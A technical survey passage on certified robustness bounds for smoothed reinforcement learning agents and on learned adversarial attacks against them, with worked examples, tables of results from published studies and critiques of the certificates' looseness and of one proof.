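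## Why is a bound with a tight theorem still loose on a given game?

A theorem can be exact for the worst-case game and still give a low bound for a particular one. Kumar and colleagues call their Policy Smoothing certificates tight, meaning that they are "best possible unless restrictive assumptions about the RL game are made". Their theorem covers every combination of game and policy in which the agent reaches a given score with probability p under noise. In at least one of these combinations, an attacker with episode budget B can reduce that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), so no higher bound would hold for all of them. In other games, the agent may do much better than the bound guarantees.

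### The game that attains the bound

The worst case that Kumar and colleagues construct is a game with one step and two actions. The agent looks only at the first number in its noisy observation. If that number is at or below a cutoff, the agent takes the action that earns the reward. Otherwise it takes the other action and earns nothing. The cutoff is σΦ⁻¹(p) above the number's true value, so the agent earns the reward with probability p when nobody attacks.

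With σ = 1, a true value of 0 and p = 0.95, the cutoff is 1.64. An attacker with B = 2 adds 2 to the first number. The agent then earns the reward only if the noise is −0.36 or lower, which happens 36% of the time, matching the formula exactly. The reward in this game depends entirely on one observation, and the attacker can put its whole budget into that observation. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the equivalent for classifiers, where the least robust model is right on noisy inputs that are likely without the attack but unlikely with it.

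The construction extends to games with many possible scores. Suppose the agent has one action for each score and chooses lower-scoring actions as the first number rises. With suitable cutoffs, this one-step game can have the same distribution of returns as any longer game. An attacker who adds B to the first number lowers the probability of reaching every score to its bound at once. Any certificate that uses only the distribution of returns under noise must also hold for this game, so it cannot be higher than the one from Policy Smoothing.

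The formula in *CAMP in the Odyssey* shows how little information goes into such a certificate. If r₁ to r_m are the sampled returns in ascending order, and qᵢ is the shifted lower bound on the probability of a return of at least rᵢ, then

certified mean = r₁q₁ + (r₂ − r₁)q₂ + … + (r_m − r_(m−1))q_m

The formula contains no states, actions or rules of the game.

### Pong played to 21 points

Kumar and colleagues' certified bound is higher than the undefended agent's return under attack in one-round Pong, but not in the full game.

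They explain that in the worst-case game, one perturbation can affect all later reward. Rounds of Pong are only loosely linked. The paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over between rounds, but the ball's position does not, so an attack that makes the agent lose one point has little effect on the next. To do the same damage in each of n rounds, an attacker needs √n times the budget for one round, or about 4.6 times for 21 rounds. The amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not grow in the same way.

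The longer game also makes their test harder to pass. The same attack budget has to cover at least 21 rounds, so the undefended agent probably keeps more of its return.

Sampling error, which they leave out of their explanation, lowers the bound further. For full Pong, they correct for it with the DKW inequality, so the certificate has to allow for a 1.36% chance of a return of −21 even if the agent wins all 10,000 sampled games 21 to 0. That agent's certified return would be only 3.5 at B = 2σ and −12 at 3σ. With Clopper–Pearson limits for all 42 possible thresholds instead, it would be about 16 at 2σ.

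### An example with 21 independent rounds

The following invented game has 21 rounds, and no round affects any other. The agent plays each round like the one-step game above, with a fresh observation and a cutoff 1.645σ above the true value, so it wins each round with probability 0.95 under noise. The attacker has a budget of B = 2σ for the whole game.

Without an attack, the agent wins 21 × 0.95 = 19.95 rounds on average.

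The game is simple enough to calculate the true worst case. If the attacker uses the whole budget on one round, the agent's chance of winning that round falls to 0.36, and it still wins 19.4 rounds on average. Spreading the budget evenly over all 21 rounds lowers the average further. Each perturbation then has size b, where 21b² = 4σ², so b is 0.436σ. The agent's chance of winning each round falls to Φ(1.645 − 0.436) = 0.887, and it wins 18.6 rounds on average.

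In this game, no attack does better than splitting the budget evenly across rounds, because each additional unit of squared perturbation in a round does less damage than the last. Observing earlier rounds does not help the attacker either, because they contain no information about later ones.

To calculate the certificate, we take the probability of winning at least k rounds from the binomial distribution for every k from 1 to 21, shift each probability with the theorem, and add the results. For the last two columns of the table, we first correct the probabilities with Clopper–Pearson limits for a sample of 10,000 games in which the scores occur about as often as expected. Each limit has 99.76% confidence, so all 21 hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

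| Rounds won | Probability under noise | Shifted, exact distribution | Shifted, Clopper–Pearson | Shifted, DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.341 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| At least 20 | 0.717 | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| At least 19 | 0.915 | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.239 |
| At least 18 | 0.981 | 0.531 | 0.498 | 0.439 |
| At least 17 | 0.9968 | 0.765 | 0.711 | 0.549 |
| At least 16 | 0.9996 | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.578 |
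| At least 15 | 0.99995 | 0.971 | 0.874 | 0.582 |
| At least 1 to at least 14 (sum of 14 terms) | Above 0.99999 each | 13.99 | 12.49 | 8.16 |
| **Certified mean** | | **17.5** | **15.7** | **10.6** |

With the exact distribution, the certificate is 1.1 rounds below the true worst case because it assumes the worst game. Correcting for sampling error lowers it by another 1.8 rounds with Clopper–Pearson or 6.9 with DKW. Even a perfect attack on this agent would leave its return 8 rounds above the DKW certificate. That whole gap would be looseness in the certificate, and about 86% of it would come from the sampling correction.

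### How the shift enlarges a small error

Without an attack, the DKW margin would lower the certified mean by less than 0.3 rounds, and the Clopper–Pearson margins would lower it by about 0.05. The shift makes these small errors much larger. If p changes slightly, the shifted probability changes by that amount multiplied by

exp(zB/σ − B²/2σ²), where z = Φ⁻¹(p)

At B = 2σ, the factor is 1 for p = 0.84, about 11 for p = 0.986 and about 88 for p = 0.9994. The errors therefore grow most for the scores the agent almost always reaches, and those scores contribute most of the certified mean.

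Larger budgets make this worse. To reduce the agent's chance of winning to one half in every round, the attacker needs 1.645σ per round, or 7.5σ in total. The true worst case is then 10.5 rounds. A bound computed from the exact distribution would still be 7.3 rounds, but with 10,000 games both sampling corrections give a bound of practically zero.

This qualifies the explanation that Kumar and colleagues give for full Pong. When the rounds are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so very low scores are extremely rare. In this example, the agent wins fewer than 8 rounds about 5 times in 100 trillion games. The theorem can give a useful bound from a probability this small, but no feasible sample is large enough to show that it is this small. At least in this game, the sample limits the bound at larger budgets much more than the theorem does.

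### Sources of looseness

Running more episodes reduces the sampling error, but reducing most other kinds of looseness requires more knowledge of the game or a certificate for a different kind of attack.

| Source of looseness | Do more episodes help? | What else would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Yes | A narrower confidence interval |
| Assumed range of rewards or Q-values | Only if the range affects a sampling margin | Knowing a narrower range, or using the full distribution of returns |
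| Different norms for the attack and the certificate | No | A certificate for the attacker's own norm |
| Action changes that do no harm | No | Knowing which actions matter |
| Ignored structure of the game | No | Knowing how far the effects of a perturbation can spread |

Playing a million games instead of 10,000 would reduce sampling error, raising the certificate in the example from 15.7 to 17.4 with Clopper–Pearson and from 10.6 to 15.0 with DKW. Switching from DKW to Clopper–Pearson therefore raises the certificate more than playing a hundred times as many games with DKW. No number of games could raise either certificate above 17.5. At the speed Kumar and colleagues report for full Pong, a million games would take about seven weeks on one machine.

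In the example, the expectation bound of Wu and colleagues would subtract 33.5 rounds from an average of 19.95. Even the best formula that uses only the mean and the range would certify 7.6 rounds. That value is exact for a game in which a single observation decides all 21 rounds, and the agent wins them all 95% of the time and none otherwise. Using the distribution of returns rules out this game and raises the bound from 7.6 to 17.5.

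In the certificate of Mu and colleagues, the sampling margin is proportional to the range of a transformed return and shrinks as the number of episodes grows, so more sampling can make up for a range that is too wide. An assumed range that is too narrow can make a bound invalid. For instance, the formula in *CAMP in the Odyssey* counts any return below the lowest sampled one as 0, which gives a valid lower bound only if returns cannot be negative. The formula would therefore need an adjustment for full Pong.

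A bound can be loose because the certificate and the attack limit changes in different norms. Suppose each observation in the example is an image of 84 × 84 pixels, and the agent reads only the first pixel. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.0052σ can reach a total ℓ2 size of 2σ. This barely changes the pixel the agent reads, so the agent still wins 19.94 rounds. The ℓ2 certificate remains at 17.5 because it also covers attackers who put the whole budget into that pixel, so running more episodes would not close the gap.

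A bound can be loose because some action changes do no harm. This loosens certificates for single actions the most, because they treat every possible change of action as a failure. Policy Smoothing lets actions change, but steps at which the agent's action makes no difference can still lower its bound when the attacker has a per-step budget ε, because the episode budget ε√H counts every step.

Suppose each round of the example lasts 100 steps and only one of them decides who wins. An attacker with ε = 0.044σ then has an episode budget of 2σ over all 2,100 steps, but can use only a tenth of it, 0.2σ, on the 21 steps that matter. The true worst case is 19.85 rounds, but the certificate is still 17.5. Certifying the higher value would require proving that attacks on the other 2,079 steps can't change who wins. CROP-LoRE's tree search can prove this by playing out the changed actions, but only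 over short horizons.

A bound can be loose because it ignores the game's structure. If we know that the rounds in the example are independent, we can apply the theorem to each round separately and then find the most damaging way to divide the budget. This gives 18.6, the true worst case. It also nearly removes the sampling problem, because 10,000 games contain 210,000 rounds, enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent wins at least 94.9% of rounds. With that estimate, the certificate is still 18.6 after rounding.

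Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) use a similar kind of knowledge in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, which certifies models that process a long stream of inputs, such as speech or motion-sensor readings. They note that existing certificates for reinforcement learning get worse as the stream gets longer, and that the tightness results suggest this may be unavoidable if each prediction can depend on the whole past. They therefore assume that each prediction depends on at most the last w inputs.

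Suppose performance at each step lies between 0 and 1, and ε is now the average size of the perturbations over the stream. Then

loss in average performance ≤ w [2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1]

The expression in brackets is the most that a perturbation of size ε to one input can change the expected performance at one step. Each input influences at most w steps, which gives the factor w. The length of the stream does not appear in the formula.

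The rounds in the example correspond to w = 1. An episode budget of 2σ allows an average perturbation of at most 0.436σ, so the agent loses at most 0.173 wins per round and keeps at least 16.3 wins in total. This is less than 17.5 because the formula allows for the most vulnerable win rate, about 0.59, instead of the actual 0.95. It is still higher than both certificates from 10,000 games. Sampling error here affects only the average without an attack, and no shift enlarges it. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi say they have not proved that their bound is tight.

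Pong does not satisfy the assumptions behind either calculation. Kumar and colleagues' network sees only the last four frames, but its earlier moves determine where the paddle is, so an old perturbation can still affect play after it has left the network's input. To certify Pong round by round, we would need a lower bound on the agent's chance of winning from every paddle position and ball momentum an attacker could bring about. The average win rate over ordinary noisy games does not provide this, because an attacker might steer the agent into starting positions that rarely occur in those games.

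## How much lower do stronger attacks push the observed return?

A stronger attack also narrows the gap between a certified bound and an attacked return. Wu and colleagues attacked their certified agents with PGD, which, like most attacks up to 2020, chooses each perturbation separately. Attackers that learn from experience have since pushed the returns of some supposedly robust agents from near normal to below zero, without a larger perturbation budget.

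### What an attack misses by looking one step ahead

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks of this kind myopic. They differ in what they treat as damage at the current step. MinBest lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. MAD (maximal action difference) changes the agent's action as much as possible, whether or not the change does harm. MinQ pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Robust SARSA (RS) does the same, but with a Q-function that the attacker trains so that small changes to the observation do not distort it.

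None of these attacks involves planning ahead. A Q-value includes future reward, but it is calculated as if nobody attacks later. Suppose a robot crossing a room loses 1 point each time it is pushed off course. Three pushes to the left in a row would bring it to a staircase, where it would lose 50 points. At the first step, a push to the left looks no worse for the robot than a push to the right, so a myopic attacker has no reason to prefer pushing left.

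### The best attacker solves a learning problem

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. From the attacker's side, the agent is just another part of the environment. In each true state s, the attacker's action is the false observation ŝ that it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state s′ then has the probability

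p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which under mild conditions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The strongest attacker with a per-step budget can therefore follow a fixed rule that assigns one false observation to each true state.

The proof requires that the agent react only to its current observation. A smoothed policy that draws fresh noise at every step meets this condition, since the noise only makes its action random. If the agent remembers earlier frames, the attacker's state must include that memory. If the attacker has a budget for the whole episode, the state must also include how much of it remains.

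*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* illustrates the result in a grid world small enough to solve exactly. The agent earns 1 point at a target and loses 1 whenever it hits a trap, and the attacker can show it any neighbouring cell instead of its own. The agent's policy uses a table instead of a neural network and is optimal without an attack. The best attacker still makes the agent hit a trap repeatedly, so the agent's total reward falls without limit. Eliminating neural network errors would therefore not make every agent safe.

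For larger environments, the same paper trains a neural network as the attacker. The network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to each number in the observation, and the program clips each change to between −ε and ε. The network learns through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. The attacker does not need access to the agent's network, because it can learn by watching the agent play.

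The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when it describes the trained attacker, since a neural network may not find the best attack.

The paper also introduces a defence called ATLA, which alternately trains an agent and an SA-RL attacker so that each learns to counter the other.

### Choosing the harmful action first

SA-RL has to choose as many numbers as the observation contains, which is 7,056 for an 84 × 84 frame. Learning which action would do the most harm is much easier, because Atari games have at most 18 actions. Sun, Zheng and colleagues therefore split their attack, PA-AD, into two parts. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which action to make the agent take in each state. An "actor", which does not learn, then uses the gradients of the agent's network to find a permitted perturbation that produces that action.

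On simulated robots, where actions are continuous, the director picks a target action and the actor brings the agent's action as close to it as possible. For a policy that samples its actions, the director picks a direction and the actor shifts the action probabilities as far that way as the budget allows. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that some attack of this form is optimal, so the director needs to search only over directions.

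The proof assumes the actor solves its problem exactly and the director learns the best possible policy. In practice, both solutions are approximate, so PA-AD can also miss the worst case. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network.

PA-AD's division of labour matters most for images. Sun, Zheng and colleagues attacked an undefended deep Q-network on Pong with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, a twentieth of one brightness level. The agent scored 21 without an attack, 20 under SA-RL, −10 under MinBest and −21 under PA-AD. The two learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, had trained for the same number of steps. On Freeway, PA-AD reduced the score from 34 to 9, while SA-RL did not lower it.

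### Agents that looked robust in 2020

SA-PPO is the counterpart of SA-DQN for simulated robots. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for SA-PPO agents and for ATLA agents that also trained with a penalty like SA-PPO's. The budget ε limits how much an attack can change each observation, measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Robot and ε | Agent | No attack | MAD (2020) | RS (2020) | SA-RL (2021) | PA-AD (2021) |
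|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker, 0.05 | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
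| Ant, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, 0.15 | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

The 2020 attacks lowered the SA-PPO agent's return on Walker by at most 18%, but PA-AD lowers it by 77%. On Ant, the agent's return under the RS attack was at least 4,708 points above the true worst case, a gap larger than its entire return without an attack. The gap was smaller elsewhere. On Hopper, for example, RS caused most of the loss that PA-AD causes.

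Training against one attacker does not guarantee robustness to another. On Ant, the ATLA agent, which had trained against SA-RL attackers, earned a return of 3,765 against a new SA-RL attacker but only 220 against PA-AD. Sun, Zheng and colleagues then trained agents against PA-AD instead. On Hopper, their agent earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, so the older attack was stronger against it.

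### More than two thousand attackers per agent

Andam and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation in 2026. They trained new agents with eight methods on three robots and attacked each of the 24 agents with 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from RS. Attackers of the same type differ in their training settings, such as the learning rate. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes, and the evaluation took about 1,380 processor-hours per agent.

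RS, the oldest of the three attacks, gave the lowest return for 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL for eight, and PA-AD for three. Before the full evaluation, Andam and colleagues had discarded agents that did badly against 40 RS attackers. That should have made RS look weaker, so the selection does not explain its success. Careful tuning of RS may explain part of it, but the agents also differ from those of 2021.

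The next table shows five of the agents. SA is trained with the SA-PPO penalty, and the four RaC agents are trained under a constraint on their estimated worst-case return.

| Robot and ε | Agent | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
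| Walker, 0.05 | SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker, 0.05 | RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

For RaC-SA on HalfCheetah, the three returns are within 30 points of each other. Similar results from such different searches make a much lower worst case less likely, though the searches could all miss the same weakness. For RaC-Mono on Walker, using SA-RL alone would have overstated the worst-case return by at least 1,500 points.

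These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so they can't be compared directly with a certified mean. An agent that falls over in a fifth of its episodes under attack would lose nothing by this measure. Andam and colleagues also report, for each method, the agent that did best under attack, which favours agents whose weaknesses the attackers happened not to find.

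### What noise did to earlier smoothed agents

Sun, Gao and Weng ran learned attackers against smoothed agents, which have a certified return, unlike the agents in the two tables above. They first smoothed existing agents by adding noise at test time, with σ = 0.1 on Pong and Freeway and 0.05 on RoadRunner. These agents came from standard training, SA-DQN, RADIAL-RL and WocaR, which trains agents to prefer actions with a good estimated worst-case return.

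On Pong, all four smoothed agents lost nearly every point without any attack. On RoadRunner, the RADIAL-RL agent's score fell from 39,620 to 13,420. Under attack, smoothing helped little or not at all on average.

Freeway seems to be an exception. All four smoothed agents scored 22.2 there without an attack, and three of them stayed between 21 and 23 at every attack size. An agent that always walks forward would produce this pattern, so these scores probably reflect agents ignoring the traffic more than robustness to the attacks.

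Sun, Gao and Weng conclude that earlier smoothed agents are not usable in practice, but their test is harsh. On Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ of at most 0.03 for almost all of their agents, which is less than a third of the noise in this test. Sun, Gao and Weng also write that earlier work added smoothing only at test time, but Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise. The results show that an agent needs training to cope with this much noise.

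### Agents trained for noise

The S-DQN agents of Sun, Gao and Weng get this training through their denoiser, while the already trained Q-network stays fixed. The denoiser learns both to remove noise and to produce frames that lead to accurate Q-values. Without it, training failed, with scores of −21 on Pong and 0 on Freeway.

S-PPO, their method for simulated robots, needs no denoiser. Both during and after training, it runs the policy network on many noisy copies of the observation and takes the median of each output. A few extreme outputs barely change a median, so a small sample is enough.

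Noise can protect an agent that has trained with it. Under an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 per pixel, an S-DQN agent scored −20.6 on Pong with noise of σ = 0.05 and 18.4 with σ = 0.1, while its score without an attack hardly changed. More noise can also lower the score without an attack, which fell from 34 to 26 on Freeway at σ = 0.15.

### An attack that allows for the noise

Ordinary PGD computes its gradient at the noiseless observation, which a smoothed agent never receives. S-PGD, by Sun, Gao and Weng, adds fresh noise before each gradient step, so over several steps it tends to find perturbations that work for most noise draws. It also runs for a fixed number of steps, without the early stopping rule that weakened the attack by Kumar and colleagues.

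Stronger attacks can push the observed return much lower. With a budget of 0.05, an S-DQN agent on Freeway scored 32.0 under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under S-PGD. On RoadRunner, the score fell from 17,740 to 0. The same change to PA-AD, called S-PA-AD, lowered the Freeway score from 19.8 to 13.0. On Pong, the stronger version of either attack lowered the score by only about a point. The weakness of ordinary PGD may so account for part of the gaps that Wu and colleagues found.

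The next table compares agents with and without smoothing. Attack budgets are ℓ∞ limits per pixel, and the attacks on the agent without smoothing are ordinary PGD and PA-AD. The last two columns give the certified bounds that Sun, Gao and Weng report for ℓ2 budgets per frame.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD or S-PGD, 0.01 | PGD or S-PGD, 0.05 | PA-AD or S-PA-AD, 0.05 | Bound, ℓ2 0.002 | Bound, ℓ2 0.005 |
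|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | RADIAL-RL, not smoothed | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | None | None |
| Pong | S-DQN, standard Q-network | 20.4 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Pong | S-DQN, RADIAL-RL Q-network | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 20 | 18 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-RL, not smoothed | 32.6 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 22.8 | None | None |
| Freeway | S-DQN, standard Q-network | 34.0 | 33.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 30 | 28 |
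| Freeway | S-DQN, RADIAL-RL Q-network | 33.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 30 | 28 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-RL, not smoothed | 39,620 | 43,520 | 620 | 3,560 | None | None |
| RoadRunner | S-DQN, standard Q-network | 47,480 | 23,320 | 0 | 0 | 25,097 | 18,001 |
| RoadRunner | S-DQN, RADIAL-RL Q-network | 39,380 | 39,360 | 13,020 | 11,220 | 29,400 | 14,001 |

The combination of S-DQN and RADIAL-RL holds up best under the larger attacks, but the learned attack lowers its Pong score by 7 points, while S-PGD barely lowers it. On Freeway, the learned attack is weaker than S-PGD against the S-DQN agent with a standard Q-network. Neither attack is reliably close to the worst case, and each score is an average over only five episodes.

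### Learned attacks on smoothed robots

Sun, Gao and Weng used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 and σ = 0.2 for S-PPO. Adding noise to the attacks made little difference here, so they used the original versions. In the table, "SA-PPO penalty" and "ATLA training" mean that S-PPO was combined with those methods.

| Robot | S-PPO variant | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Bound, ℓ2 0.002 | Bound, ℓ2 0.01 |
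|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Standard | 4,552 | 4,386 | 3,203 | 944 | 1,077 | 4,585 | 2,189 |
| Walker | SA-PPO penalty | 4,566 | 4,537 | 4,241 | 4,085 | 4,026 | 4,496 | 4,420 |
| Walker | ATLA training | 4,897 | 4,460 | 2,170 | 5,010 | 2,980 | 4,781 | 1,746 |
| Hopper | Standard | 3,583 | 2,765 | 1,049 | 995 | 1,190 | 1,959 | 1,206 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO penalty | 2,894 | 2,896 | 2,428 | 1,579 | 1,523 | 2,783 | 2,661 |
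| Hopper | ATLA training | 3,770 | 2,557 | 1,752 | 2,595 | 1,927 | 1,935 | 1,217 |

With the SA-PPO penalty, the Walker agent keeps 88% of its return under the strongest attack, compared with 21% for the standard S-PPO agent.

Learned attacks sometimes fail to lower the return at all. With ATLA training, the Walker agent scored higher under SA-RL than without an attack. On Humanoid, a more complex robot, a standard S-PPO agent scored 6,956 without an attack, 6,785 under SA-RL and 265 under PA-AD. Without the PA-AD result, the agent would have looked almost immune to learned attacks.

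### Why the guarantees and the attacks do not meet

Several attacked returns in these tables are far below the certified bounds beside them. This is consistent with the proofs, because the attacks are much larger than those the certificates cover. On an 84 × 84 frame, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 permits an ℓ2 change of 0.84, which is 168 times the largest certified budget. On Hopper, which has 11 numbers per observation, the attack can reach an ℓ2 size of 0.25, or 25 times the largest certified budget.

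The certificates also apply to a different policy from the one attacked, because they assume that the agent acts on one noisy copy of each observation, whereas the attacked agents combine several. On Pong, an S-DQN agent scores 20.4 when it votes over five copies and 18.2 when it uses one. The bound is a percentile and the other returns are means, so the bound can be higher than the mean return without an attack. For the standard S-PPO agent on Walker, the bound is 4,585 and that mean is 4,552.

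Some of the RoadRunner bounds also lack statistical support. Sun, Gao and Weng set the horizon to 2,500 steps, so with σ = 0.05, an ℓ2 budget of 0.005 per frame adds up to 5σ over an episode. Certifying the median at that budget requires the 0.00003rd percentile of returns under noise alone, but they sampled only 1,000 episodes. Scores in this game are multiples of 100, so the reported 14,001 looks like an interpolation just above the lowest sampled return. A sample of 1,000 episodes can certify the median only up to 2.75σ, or a budget of 0.00275 per frame on RoadRunner.

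On Pong and Freeway, all the reported budgets are within this limit, but the correction for sampling error is too small. At a budget of 0.005, the second-lowest of the 1,000 returns would be a safe bound at 95% confidence, but the formula uses roughly the fifth-lowest.

One of their guarantees covers the attack budget, but it only limits how far each action can change and does not bound the return. For S-PPO, under an ℓ2 change of size ε, the median of each output stays between two percentiles of the outputs under noise. For the Hopper attack, these are the 11th and 89th percentiles, ignoring sampling error.

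### What remains unknown at the certified budgets

The true worst case cannot be higher than the ordinary return, because doing nothing is a permitted attack. This limit applies even when no attack has been run at the certified budget. For S-PPO with the SA-PPO penalty on Walker, the certified median at an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 is 4,420, and the mean return without an attack is 4,566. Ignoring the differences in policy and statistic, an attack could lower the return by only about 150 points, or 3%.

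The range of possible worst-case returns is much wider for the standard S-PPO agent on Walker. Its bound falls from 4,368 at a budget of 0.008 to 2,189 at 0.01. The percentile used for the bound also drops, from about the 9th to the 5th, so the fall probably comes from a small share of bad episodes that occur under noise alone. With a single noisy copy per step, the agent averages 4,654 without an attack. The true worst case at 0.01 could therefore be almost anywhere between about 2,200 and 4,650.

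A learned attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 could narrow this range by attacking the agent that acts on one noisy copy. Because the noise is fresh at each step, the attacker still faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Wu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues did not train attackers in this way, and Sun, Gao and Weng did so only at much larger budgets. Weaker attacks or the return without any attack therefore set the upper side of the gap for the policies these three groups certified.

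## Do newer smoothing certificates give higher bounds?

Stronger attacks and higher certified bounds both narrow the gap between the bound and the return under attack. In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues report that their method, ReCePS, gives higher bounds than Policy Smoothing. This is surprising because ReCePS uses only the returns of noisy episodes, and Policy Smoothing already gives the best possible bound for a certificate that uses only those returns.

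### How far an attack moves the distribution

Let p(τ) be the probability of a complete episode τ when nobody attacks, and q(τ) its probability under attack. Their ratio z = q/p shows how much more or less likely the attack makes that episode. An f-divergence summarises all these ratios in one number:

D(q‖p) = average of f(z) over episodes without an attack

The function f must be convex (curving upwards or straight) and satisfy f(1) = 0. If the attack changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is 0.

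With f(z) = ½|z − 1|, the divergence is the total variation distance. Suppose an agent loses 10% of its games without an attack and 30% with one. The ratio is 3 for a loss and 0.78 for a win, so the divergence is ½(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.22) = 0.2. This is the share of games the attack turned from wins into losses.

Nobody can calculate q for every attack, but the noise limits how far q can be from p. For the total variation distance, the limit is 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. ReCePS converts the budget into a limit d on the distance between p and q, then looks for the lowest mean return that any distribution within d of p could have.

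### From the distance to a bound

Searching for that distribution directly would mean choosing a ratio z for every possible episode. ReCePS instead solves the dual problem, which has only two unknowns, ν and η:

bound = max over ν > 0 and η of ν [η − E f*(η + d − J/ν)]

Here J is the return of a noisy episode, E is the average over such episodes, and f*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over all positive y. ν is the penalty for moving the distribution further from p, and η keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

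Any permitted pair of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, and the best pair gives the highest one. Mu and colleagues can therefore choose the pair using 1,000 noisy episodes and then compute the bound from 10,000 new ones. They allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality.

For ℓ1 budgets, they use the total variation distance. In the worst case, the attacker moves a share d of the probability from the highest returns to the lowest return the game allows. In the earlier invented game, scores run from 0 to 3, and the agent scores at least 1 in 99% of episodes, at least 2 in 95% and 3 in 60%. At B = σ, d is 0.383. Changing the score from 3 to 0 in that share of episodes lowers the mean from 2.54 to 1.39.

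For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, with f(z) = max(z − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0). When λ is 1 or more, only episodes that the attack makes more than λ times as likely contribute to the divergence. Setting λ to 1 gives the total variation distance again. They try different values of λ and keep the one that gives the highest bound.

The table compares the bounds on the mean score in the invented game, leaving out sampling error.

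| Episode budget | Policy Smoothing | ReCePS, hockey-stick | ReCePS, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.88 | 1.62 | 1.39 |
| 2σ | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3σ | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

For a game with only two possible returns, the hockey-stick divergence with the right λ gives the same bound as Policy Smoothing. With more possible returns, each return has its own best λ. Policy Smoothing in effect uses the best λ for each return, while ReCePS has to use a single λ for all of them.

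### The reported improvement

Mu and colleagues nevertheless report higher bounds than Policy Smoothing. They tested CartPole with noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4 and episode budgets up to 1.0, and Freeway with noise levels of 0.03 and 0.05 and budgets up to 0.4. All the bounds have 99% confidence. The paper plots the results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly. The improvement appears as the budget grows and is clearest on Freeway. The two bounds are closer at higher noise levels.

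ReCePS was also faster on CartPole, taking 0.016 seconds per budget compared with 0.039, while both methods took 0.03 seconds on Freeway. The difference hardly matters because both methods need the 10,000 episodes, which take far longer to play.

Mu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bound is always at least as high as the one from Policy Smoothing, but it misapplies Jensen's inequality. The inequality compares a function of a weighted average with the weighted average of the function, and the weights must add up to 1. The proof uses the probabilities of reaching each score or a higher one as weights, and these usually add up to more than 1. In the invented game, the first two are already 0.99 and 0.95. The table above gives a counterexample to the proof's conclusion.

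The claim still doesn't hold when we include sampling error. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, the Hoeffding margin in a win-or-lose game is 0.0163, the same as the DKW margin that Policy Smoothing can use. In games with more than two possible scores, we can write the ReCePS bound as a sum of one term per score, and no term is larger than the matching term in the Policy Smoothing bound with the DKW margin. A correctly computed ReCePS bound can therefore equal that Policy Smoothing bound but not exceed it.

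Policy Smoothing can do better still with Clopper–Pearson limits, which Kumar and colleagues used on CartPole. *CAMP in the Odyssey* also uses them for games that pay 0 or 1 point per step. Suppose a CartPole agent with σ = 0.2 scores the full 200 points in every sampled episode. The highest bounds at 99% confidence, taking 0 as the lowest possible score, are then:

| Episode budget | ReCePS, or Policy Smoothing with DKW | Policy Smoothing with Clopper–Pearson |
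|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 174 | 196 |
| 0.4 | 111 | 173 |
| 0.6 | 39 | 107 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 6 |

### Where the higher curves could come from

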